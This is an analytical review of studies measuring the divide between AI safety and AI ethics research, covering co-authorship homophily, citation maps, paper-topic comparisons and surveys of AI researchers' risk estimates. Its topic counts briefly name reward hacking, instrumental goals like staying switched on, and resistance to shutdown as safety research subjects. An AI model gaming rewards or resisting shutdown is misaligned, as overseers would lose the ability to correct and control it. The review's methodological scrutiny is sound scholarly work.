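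Of those 4,564 people, 1,233 were pure safety authors, 1,003 were pure ethics authors and 2,328 were mixed. The mixed group is 51% of the total, which is surprising in a study of a "schism". But one stray ethics keyword is enough to classify a safety researcher as mixed, so many of these people may not think of themselves as working in both fields. Someone who picked two papers at random from the pool would be classified as mixed 59% of the time, rising to 81% with three papers. The actual share is lower, so repeat authors do specialize, though often not completely.

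### What the 83.1% counts

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This cannot be right, because they define a pure safety author as having no paper with an ethics keyword and a pure ethics author as having none with a safety keyword, so the two cannot have written a paper together. A network of only pure authors would have a homophily of 100%, so the cross-field links must involve people whom the study classifies as mixed.

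It is not obvious how the calculation treated the mixed authors, but Roytburg and Miller must have put at least some of them on one side or the other before counting, because the published numbers fit a network with only two kinds of author. For every cross-field link, a safety figure of 73.5% implies 2.77 links within safety, and an ethics figure of 68.2% implies 2.14 within ethics. In-group links are then 4.92 out of every 5.92, or 83.1%. The same calculation reproduces every other row of the homophily table, for authors and for papers, to within rounding. The overall figure can be higher than the figure for either field without counting links between two mixed authors as in-group. The eight-author network shows the same pattern and has no mixed authors.

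This makes the finding milder. It seems to be that five in six collaborations (83%) are between people who lean the same way, and much of that would be due to chance, since random mixing would give a homophily of about 51% with links divided as these figures imply. The difference is still large, and Roytburg and Miller report that the result is highly significant under both of their null models.

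Those null models are too easy to beat, though. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels would tend to match even if every paper's topic were assigned at random. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always match. Shuffling labels among authors removes this built-in similarity. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' scores.

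Rewiring has a related problem, which is that a paper with ten authors creates 45 links at once, and a rewired network contains no such clusters. *N-body decomposition of bipartite networks* notes that any paper with three or more authors produces "trivial triangles" of collaborators. In a network of mathematicians that Newman and Park examined, two people with a collaborator in common had a 15% chance of having worked together, compared with 0.015% if partners were random. Newman and Park argue that the division of social networks into groups can explain such gaps. In a co-authorship network, each paper is such a group.

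Mistakes in the labels could inflate homophily as well. *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) showed that predicted labels give biased estimates when the errors of linked people are correlated. In its simulations, two classifiers with nearly identical accuracy had average biases of 2.5% and 7.5%. Correlated errors are likely here, because a misleading abstract shifts the labels of all its coauthors in the same direction and makes them look alike. Roytburg and Miller checked a sample of the language model's filtering decisions by hand and found high agreement, but that does not establish that the homophily figure is accurate.

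Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids part of the difficulty. Its nodes are papers, each with its own score, and two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily is 71.2%, against about 52% for random mixing. Roytburg and Miller say it is lower than in the first network because a small number of authors publish on both sides. Among links that involve a safety paper, 46.5% lead to another safety paper and 53.5% to an ethics paper. Under random mixing, about 75% would lead to an ethics paper, so safety authors do tend to stay in their own field. Still, it is odd that most of these links lead to ethics papers when the study calls the literature "densely insular".

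### Do a few people hold the fields together?

The other prominent claim is that contact between the fields is fragile. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors and asked how many of them ran through the people with the most co-authors. They looked at the top 1%, which is about 46 people, and the top 5%, about 228. Then they deleted the best-connected authors, up to 200 of them, and measured again. These are the percentages of cross-field paths that ran through each group:

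| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: labels shuffled | Top 1%: links rewired | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: labels shuffled | Top 5%: links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 28.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 18.3 |

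Of the paths between the fields, 58.0% run through just 1% of authors. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, 52.9% still run through the same people. Prolific authors are on most of the paths between any two sets of people in this network. The actual division between the fields adds about five percentage points, and less than two for the top 5% of authors. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

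The zeros are even less informative, because once the hundred best-connected authors are removed, nobody in the top 1% is left to carry a path. The null models show zero for the same reason. (With 46 people in the group, the zero should appear after 50 removals, so the group was probably a little larger or the ranking slightly different.) The two communities are still connected after the hundred removals, since the top 5% still carry 81.8% of the cross-field paths. *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc's blog post about the study, mistakenly concludes that removing the top 1% of bridge authors leaves the communities completely disconnected.

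Roytburg and Miller also write that the decline "far outpaces the decay in our null models". The share held by the top 1% does fall slightly faster, in percentage points, than in the null models over the first 50 removals. But the share held by the top 5% falls less than in either null model, by 37 points over 200 removals compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. In the abstract, they write that 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of bridging connections, but the figure in the table is for authors.

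Losing a few dozen very productive people would reduce contact between the fields, as it would between almost any two groups of researchers.

### How far apart are they?

Counting hops is a more direct way to measure distance. These are the percentages of author pairs that have a path between them of the given length or shorter:

| Hops | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
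| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

Within three co-authorship hops, cross-field pairs are the least likely to be connected. Within five hops, a safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected than two ethics authors. Within seven, the cross-field rate is only one point below the average of the two within-field rates, and the difference is no longer significant.

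Safety is the outlier in this table because its researchers are unusually close to one another. Ethics is loosely knit, perhaps because a computer scientist who measures error rates and a lawyer who writes about accountability have few occasions to write together. The network is therefore hard to describe as two tight clusters with a gap between them.

Roytburg and Miller instead emphasize that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs have a path between them after five hops, when chance would predict 21.5%. But the average within-field rate, 19.3%, is also below 21.5%, and the ethics–ethics rate is only 15.0%. By this benchmark, ethics researchers are more cut off from each other than from safety researchers. The benchmark may be high because the shuffled labels used to compute it can land on anyone in the network, including mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more links, in which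 case it partly measures how productive people are.

### How the choice of words and venues shapes the map

The language model removed irrelevant papers, but keyword counts still determined whether the rest were classified as safety or ethics. The safety keywords include "explainability", which matters just as much to people who study credit scoring, and general terms such as "testing" and "validation". "AI transparency" is a safety keyword, while "transparency" is an ethics keyword. A fairness researcher who mentions validation in an abstract can therefore be counted as partly a safety researcher.

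The relative sizes of the two fields depend on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller, who count work on robustness and explainability as safety, found roughly equal numbers of ethics and safety papers. Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition on papers from ten venues, most of which Roytburg and Miller also covered, and found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The two studies agree closely about which papers are ethics. Nobody has yet recalculated homophily with the narrower definition. It could go up, because that definition leaves out explainability, where the two fields naturally meet, but the result would also depend on who writes the papers on robustness.

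Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to "separate conferences" and recommend shared venues, with joint tracks and mixed review panels. Silva and Oduro's data cast some doubt on this explanation. They found only 63 safety papers at the ethics conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, but 66% of the ethics papers and 97% of the safety papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences. Most authors in the two fields already publish in the same places, so shared venues alone are unlikely to end the divide.

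Conference papers are also a poor sample of AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that often publishes on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum popular with rationalists. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the outlet that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has collected other reasons from researchers outside universities: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they do not know how to write machine learning papers, and they are busy.

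Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints to avoid counting papers twice and because preprints have not passed peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included them. Excluding preprints probably makes the fields look closer than they are, because a network built from conference papers misses many people who already work with everyone they want to talk to, and these people are unlikely to have many co-authors in AI ethics.

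The network provides no evidence about critical AI. It was built with only two sides, ethics and safety, and a paper about the labour of data workers would match an ethics keyword such as "labor rights" and count as ethics. There are also few such papers. Silva and Oduro put 58 papers under labour and data work and 42 under decolonial and Global South perspectives, together 2.4% of their ethics papers. Neither study covers books or humanities journals. Humanities scholars also often write alone, and an author who always writes alone has no links in the network, however well connected they are otherwise.

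### A map of AI safety on its own

In a smaller project, a group of social science PhD students, including Anna Thieser, mapped co-authorship within AI safety and posted the map on LessWrong, asking readers to check it. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark works and comparing their selection with four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. To stop large teams from dominating the map, the students gave links between co-authors less weight when a paper had more authors.

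More than 95% of the authors are connected in a single co-authorship network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions, but universities are more central because the companies' researchers write mostly with their own colleagues. Fewer than 10% of authors have had more than one affiliation, but they make up over 60% of those who appear most often on the shortest paths between other authors. Most of them moved between institutions in mid-career. Researchers studying the network compare AI safety to a "trading zone", where different kinds of institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent.

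Commenters on the forum thought the sample was much too small. One pointed out that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested that universities might look central only because programmes like MATS borrow mentors from elsewhere. The students agreed that they needed to check this. Another commenter wanted citations included, but Thieser replied that co-authorship is easier to interpret, since a citation may be praise or an attack.

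The hand-picked canon contains no ethics papers, so it can't be used to measure the distance between the two fields, but it is a useful comparison for the claim about brokers. A small number of mobile people also connect the network inside AI safety, and nobody takes this as a sign that AI safety is two hostile camps. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field*, a project to chart the field's co-authorship and citation networks, could show whether the same is true of AI ethics.

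## What papers study and whether they engage the other field

Citations and the text of papers can show whether people who never write papers together still read each other's work. Nobody appears to have used citation records to measure the distance between AI ethics, AI safety and critical AI, although databases already hold many millions of them. The fullest evidence comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared the text of about 3,550 ethics and safety papers. They found that the two fields share many topics, but that fewer than 5% of the papers discuss the other field at any length.

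### Three kinds of citation link

Suppose there are three papers. E is an ethics paper about biased hiring software, S is a safety paper about reward hacking, and T could be about anything. A *citation network* links papers if one cites the other, and it can connect E and S in three ways:

- *direct citation*, where S cites E or E cites S;
- *co-citation*, where T cites both E and S;
- *bibliographic coupling*, where E and S both cite T.

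The two indirect links also have a strength. Let c(x, y) be 1 if paper x cites paper y and 0 if it does not. Then, adding up over every possible T:

co-citation strength = Σ c(T, E) × c(T, S)

coupling strength = Σ c(E, T) × c(S, T)

Coupling is fixed once E and S are published, because their reference lists don't change. Co-citation depends on later authors citing both papers, so it can keep growing for decades. *Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Blockchain Research and Applications* (2025) credits Henry Small with introducing co-citation analysis in 1973.

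Direct citation is the best test of whether researchers in one field read the other's work. Co-citation shows whether later authors think of the two fields together, although a survey of "AI risks" can cite an ethics paper on one page and a safety paper on another without connecting them. Coupling shows whether the fields build on the same sources, but a shared source may be trivial, such as a standard machine learning method that everyone cites.

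Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citation data are noisy, run in one direction and are an imperfect sign of how readers received a work. The noise is a real problem, but the direction is useful here. If safety papers regularly cited ethics papers but were never cited back, a co-authorship network would not show this. A citation study would also need a baseline, because if safety papers are 1% of what an ethics author might reasonably cite, one should expect a reference list to include none.

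### What citation studies have found

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains a Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used keywords to find candidate clusters and then judged random samples of papers by hand. They kept eight clusters, with 15,197 papers, on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what to aim for).

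The literature on superintelligence was in a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers, separate from the other eight. Its most-cited works included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was supposed to turn worries about superintelligence into engineering problems, was there too. So the citation record showed a gap between the philosophical and technical literature within AI safety before anyone had looked for one between safety and ethics.

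Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, searched the same map for research on trustworthy AI and found 18 clusters. Algorithmic fairness has its own cluster, explainable machine learning has another, and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) take up several more. These clusters are much too small to show the divide between the fields. The map has more than 120,000 of them, and gender bias in word embeddings is in a different cluster from algorithmic fairness, though both are plainly AI ethics.

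Toney and Probasco also listed the ten papers that the 18 clusters cite most. Five are on adversarial attacks, three are on explaining models, two are on training a model across many devices, and none comes from the fairness cluster. This may be because researchers on the technical side don't read fairness papers, or the list may mostly reflect cluster size, since a large cluster produces many citations to its own classics. Their chart of citations between clusters doesn't settle the question, because they drew a line wherever there were more than four citations in a year, without estimating how many to expect by chance.

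On the ethics side, Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, ran co-citation analyses on 6,084 articles that mention both artificial intelligence and ethics in the title, abstract or keywords. This excludes safety papers that never use the word "ethics", so the analysis has no second field to compare. The search also kept journal articles but left out most conference papers, so it covers a different ethics literature from the one at FAccT and AIES. *BMJ Open* has the second-highest count, with 98 articles. It publishes many plans for medical studies, and their abstracts routinely include a paragraph on ethics approval, so some of the 98 are probably not about AI ethics.

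Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers by topic but did not trace citations. They classified AI ethics as a branch of AI safety and fairness as part of technical safety, so they treated ethics and safety as one field.

These studies give very different estimates of the literature's size. *Who cares about trust?*, a post from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 29,858 articles in five years for the 18 clusters. It gives about the same number for AI safety, from a separate count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 1,780 safety papers.

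None of these studies maps citations between all three communities, and no other study seems to. The Northeastern University project may come closest because it plans to collect papers from PhilPapers, JSTOR and a preprint server, and JSTOR includes humanities journals where critical AI scholars publish. But the project is about AI ethics, so it would include safety papers mainly as citations in ethics papers.

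### A comparison of 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh released their study in March 2026 and revised it in October. The March version compared the two fields' topics and described four ways a paper can deal with the other field, but did not count how many papers did each. In October they added the counts and an analysis of the arguments in the papers that engage with the other field. The ethics collection also grew from 1,770 to 1,775 papers.

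The ethics papers are everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018 except proposals for talks and workshops. Of the safety papers, 383 come from the same team's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which took a broad view of the field and presented it as a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. The other 1,397 come from individual researchers and from 35 organisations, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Meta, RAND and Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab.

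To compare topics, they drew up a separate list of risks and remedies for each field. The ethics list has 60 risks and 79 remedies, and the safety list has 56 risks and 70 remedies. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract, in random order, and gave each paper up to three categories from its own field's list. In another pass, the same researcher could choose from both lists. A topic counts as shared when papers from one field often fit a category from the other field's list.

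### What the fields work on, and where they overlap

Nearly half of the ethics papers (843) deal with bias in automated decision-making. Safety research is spread across more topics and focuses less on catastrophe than its reputation suggests. Its largest risk category, with 282 papers, is "suboptimal modeling choices". Instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, come up in 120 papers, reward hacking in 97, self-improving AI in 37, resistance to shutdown in 34, and the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons in 21.

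The ethics collection also includes a modest number of papers on some typical concerns of critical AI, with 75 on corporate capture of regulation, 40 on AI hype and 16 on the abuse of crowdworkers and other data workers.

The two fields also use different methods. In 290 of the ethics papers, the remedy is to involve affected people or communities in the design of a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Only the safety researchers in this collection study ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

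Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven risks that both fields study: opaque models, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor transparency about data, changes in the data a system receives after training, and malicious use. They note that the fields can study the same topic for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, whereas safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. In work on models that anyone can download, ethics researchers mostly ask about accountability and safety researchers about misuse.

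Their category counts allow a rough comparison of how much work each field does on some similar topics. The two collections are almost the same size, so the numbers are directly comparable:

| Topic | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 153 | 150 |
| Learning people's values or preferences | 114 | 122 |
| Unreliable benchmarks | 46 | 123 |
| Resistance to adversarial attacks | 28 | 131 |
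| Coping with unfamiliar data | 13 | 217 |

The categories don't match exactly, because the safety category for audits also includes general risk assessments, and ethics has a separate category of 78 papers on keeping a system fair when its data change. Still, the two fields put about equal effort into audits and into learning human values, but very unequal effort into robustness.

In the March version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh called the work on human values perhaps the most striking overlap, and value alignment is again the main meeting point in the October version. Ethics researchers study how to find out what different groups value. Safety researchers try to build those values into machines, for example with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It makes sense that the fields meet here, because anyone building a system to follow human values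 has to decide whose values to use, and anyone who has decided still needs a system that will follow them.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

The four *engagement modes* are:

- *radical confrontation*, in which a paper mainly tries to discredit the other field;
- *disengagement*, the "refusal or withdrawal from substantive engagement";
- *compartmentalized coexistence*, in which each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only rhetorically;
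- *critical bridging*, in which a paper sets out the disagreements and looks in good faith for common work.

To sort papers into these modes, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full text of each one and score it on two scales:

| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses the other field as a field | Stays within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
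| 2 | Names or cites the other field in passing | Mentions its concerns but keeps them separate, or borrows its techniques |
| 3 | Makes its positions, or the tensions between the fields, a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes the relationship, or the other field's positions, the central topic | Builds a joint framing, method or proposal |

A paper that scores low on both engagement and integration is disengaged, and one that scores high on both is bridging. A polemic scores high on engagement and low on integration. A coexistence paper scores low on engagement and high on integration, because it presents both fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements. The model also had to supply short quotations and a reason for its scores, so individual judgments are easy to check.

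Most papers (95.4%) are disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 are examples of coexistence, 59 of bridging and 32 of confrontation. Confrontation accounts for 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about 6). About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers, and bridging is nearly twice as common. Ethics papers are about four times as likely to attack safety as safety papers are to attack ethics, but safety papers are more likely to mention the other field at all (40% against 25%). This pattern doesn't fit either side's complaints very well. In August 2026, Bo and colleagues described the four modes as "common forms of engagement", but three of them were uncommon in the October counts of papers.

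The October revision also found almost no joint work on robustness. This is surprising, since a model that treats groups equally in one hospital may not do so in another with different patients, which is a failure of both robustness and fairness. But the language model's instructions for using the integration scale may explain part of the result. Under those instructions, showing how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination "is not enough by itself" to count as integration. The paper must also present the two problems as concerns of the two fields. A paper on fixing the hospital's model would therefore get a low score if it didn't mention AI safety or AI ethics, even though both fields should want that work.

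### Is silence a refusal?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as something people do on purpose, like deflecting hard questions with a call to focus on the technical work. But they mostly measure whether a paper leaves out the other field's topics, and a specialised paper leaves out most topics. Someone writing an eight-page paper on a new fairness metric has no obvious reason to discuss deceptive AI, so leaving it out is not a refusal to engage. The problem is worse in the broad safety collection, which includes 124 papers on making reinforcement learning more efficient or adaptable and 154 on the risks of robots and other systems in the physical world. Few of the researchers who wrote these papers would have considered discussing AI ethics and decided against it.

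The study does not compare this figure with figures for other research areas, so it cannot show whether the figure is unusual. A comparison could measure how often papers on robot safety discuss the positions of people who study language models, or how often papers on fairness metrics discuss labour law. If 95% of those papers were also disengaged, the figure for ethics and safety would reflect ordinary academic specialisation, but if only 70% were, the higher figure for ethics and safety would need another explanation.

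The disengagement and coexistence categories also appear to overlap. If 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field, about 1,150 papers do so, but only 163 papers fall outside the disengaged group. Nearly 1,000 papers must therefore mention the other field and still count as disengaged. Many of them probably mention it only in the introduction. This closely resembles the study's definition of coexistence, which is acknowledging the other side only rhetorically. Under a looser reading of that definition, coexistence could cover many times more than the 72 papers counted.

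The two fields don't seem to engage closely with each other. Even without a baseline, 59 bridging papers in more than seven years is very few for two communities that both say they want to prevent harm from AI. But indifference, or just having different jobs, would explain the evidence at least as well as hostility would.

### How far to trust the scores

Simple agreement between raters means little when one answer is so common. If two people each called 95% of papers disengaged at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use *kappa*, which corrects for this:

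kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In the hand check, the initial values for the two scales were 0.48 and 0.38, so agreement was less than halfway from chance to perfect. The values rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers saw the model's reasons and revised their scores. Some revisions probably corrected oversights, since a model that reads the whole paper can find a passage that a person missed. But the revised values no longer measure independent judgment, so the initial values better indicate how clear the categories are.

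They checked only 100 of the disengaged papers by hand. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, the error rate for the whole group could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 papers. That would change the 95.4% figure only slightly, but it could greatly change the counts for the other modes, which total 163 papers. The ranking of coexistence, bridging and confrontation is therefore much less certain than the finding that all three are rare.

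The topic counts have been checked less. One person assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts, so we don't know whether someone else would have chosen the same ones.

### Which papers are missing

The two collections were also assembled differently. The ethics collection includes everything that two conferences published, including essays and critiques, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected the safety papers and left out anything that did not focus on AI safety. A FAccT essay attacking AI safety would be included automatically, but a safety researcher's essay attacking AI ethics might not pass the filter, and would probably be a blog post, which they excluded. The finding that ethics papers are four times as confrontational may therefore partly reflect where each community publishes its complaints.

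In the study, a paper's field also depends on where it was found, so most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted at ethics conferences would be classed as ethics papers. A safety researcher's paper about safety at AIES could then look like an ethics paper that engages deeply with safety. On the other hand, the study sets aside "sociotechnical AI safety", an attempt to bring social science into AI safety, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it a natural candidate for bridging the two fields.

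As in the co-authorship study, critical AI papers count as ethics papers, and the "other field" for an ethics paper is always safety. A critical scholar who attacks AI safety therefore counts as an ethics researcher confronting safety, while one who attacks ethics programmes as cover for companies may count as disengaged. The ethics side also lacks journal articles, including Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper.

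### Are safety papers becoming more like ethics papers?

In the March version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reported that the two literatures are growing more alike, and that safety is doing most of the moving. They used a program that turns each title and abstract into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors a and b is

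(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Year by year, the average similarity between ethics papers and safety papers has risen. Safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper, while ethics papers have not moved closer to the average safety paper in the same way. The finding is still in the October revision, but only in the supplementary material.

The paper warns that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. That could explain a general rise in similarity, but it doesn't easily explain why the movement is one-sided, since ethics researchers use these tools too. A likelier explanation is that safety researchers now study different things. Much of the older safety research was about simulated agents and robots, while much of the recent work is about language models that talk to the public. An abstract about a chatbot and its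 users will resemble an ethics abstract even if its author has read no ethics. One could test this by checking whether ordinary machine learning papers, by people in neither community, have moved towards ethics by the same amount.

If safety researchers are learning from ethics, their direct citations of ethics papers should have risen along with the similarity. If those citations stayed flat, the researchers are more likely arriving at the same problems on their own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry about this kind of reinvention, and Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that it was likely in a field where so many ideas stayed in preprints and blog comments.

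## What surveys of AI researchers show

Papers are a poor guide to what researchers believe, so several teams have surveyed AI researchers directly since 2019. In one of the two best-known results, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In the other, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. These results can both be right, because a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about other risks. The surveys cover AI researchers in general, and nobody seems to have surveyed ethics, safety and critical scholars as distinct groups.

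### A 5% chance of extinction

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 5% figure in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five large AI conferences or in a leading machine learning journal. The team offered payment and didn't mention risk in the invitation, so that people who were already worried would be no more likely than others to reply. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

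Every respondent estimated the long-run effects of machines that can do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Each one also received one of three questions about extinction, at random:

| What respondents estimated the chance of | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
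| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

A minority gave much higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean answer to the question about future AI advances with no time limit was 16.2%.

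The answers are not quite consistent, because respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave slightly higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI by any route, which includes loss of control. The doubled median exaggerates the inconsistency. Hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%. A more informative summary is that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of disaster.

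### The greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers on a preprint server and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The team chose not to ask for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

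3,718 people answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Bias (4.5%), alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) were less common.

O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure for existential risk "a corrective" to the safety community's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. But the figure for bias is barely higher, although nearly half of the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected are about bias. A low figure therefore probably doesn't mean that AI researchers consider a topic unimportant.

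The same survey shows that the share of people who put a harm first can be a small fraction of the share who worry about it. Tech Brew (2025) reports that when respondents could tick harms on a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. When the same people had to name one worry, 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy.

### Adding up the categories

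The 3% also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Someone who wrote about AI escaping human control could end up under "alignment and control", "advanced AI" or "disempowerment" rather than "existential risk". Here are some of the UCL categories, grouped by the community that typically raises them:

| Worry | UCL categories | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of AI safety | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6%, disempowerment 1.0% | 12.0% |
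| Typical of AI ethics | Bias 4.5%, privacy 4.0%, inequality 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Typical of critical AI | Hype 5.1%, power concentration 3.9%, profit-driven development 3.2%, tech companies 2.1% | 14.3% |
| How people use AI | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, overuse 3.3%, uncritical use 3.0% | 26.8% |

These sums are upper limits, because one answer can count in several categories. The percentages for the whole list add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into roughly 1.4 categories. The true share for the safety group could be as low as 4.0%, if everyone in the other four categories also mentioned alignment and control. But the overlap is probably small. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of the four categories about use, only slightly below the 26.8% those categories add up to. A similar overlap would put the safety group at about 11%,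 more than three times the headline figure.

The groupings are debatable. The sample answer for "advanced AI" calls AGI "the most interesting one", which doesn't express a fear of catastrophe. Some complaints about hype come from people who think the public exaggerates AI's dangers, and a critical scholar might not want them as allies. Some answers grouped under malicious use could also refer to catastrophes, such as engineered viruses. Karanam, the survey's primary coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific misuse, and concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

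When similar worries are grouped together, the answers don't show that most AI researchers share the priorities of any one of the three communities. Each community's typical concerns are about equally common, and the largest group of answers is about what people do with AI, which all three communities study.

### How both figures can be right

A researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing extinction and be nearly certain that it is already spreading misinformation. If asked to name one worry, this person may well say misinformation. If half of all researchers were like this, concern about extinction would look widespread in a survey about extinction but would hardly show up in a survey about the greatest worry.

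Grace and colleagues found this pattern within their own sample. About half of their respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Misinformation came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Ranked by extreme concern alone, biased systems that worsen injustice came sixth and a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because of badly set goals seventh. These respondents had also answered the questions about extinction, so the two surveys can't conflict only because they reached different people.

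Timing probably explains part of it. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at every task by 2047, which made a takeover a distant problem. Of the respondents, 54% called the problem of AI that does "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems. In the UCL survey, 5% of people who consider AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't.

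The figures are compatible, but individual respondents may still be inconsistent. Anyone who ranks dangers by multiplying probability by harm would seldom put misinformation ahead of a 10% chance of extinction. Perhaps most people worry more about what is likely and near than about what is worst, or perhaps many respondents gave a probability they didn't fully believe. The anonymised data from the AI Impacts survey are public, so someone could check whether respondents who gave extinction a probability of 10% or more were more concerned than others about the scenario with badly set goals. If they weren't, the probabilities would be weaker evidence of what respondents believe.

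### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey was framed in ways that "undermine the value of its findings". They object mainly that it treats researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks in other terms. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

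Some of the researchers invited to take the survey also criticized it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day surpass people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

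The assumption Dietterich objects to appears in the question about long-run effects but not in the three extinction questions. It also doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the question that includes it had the lower mean (9%, compared with 16.2%).

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 after UCL had published its first results, defends the survey on several grounds:

- The team asked about extinction in several ways and got similar answers.
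- Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey had mentioned extinction.
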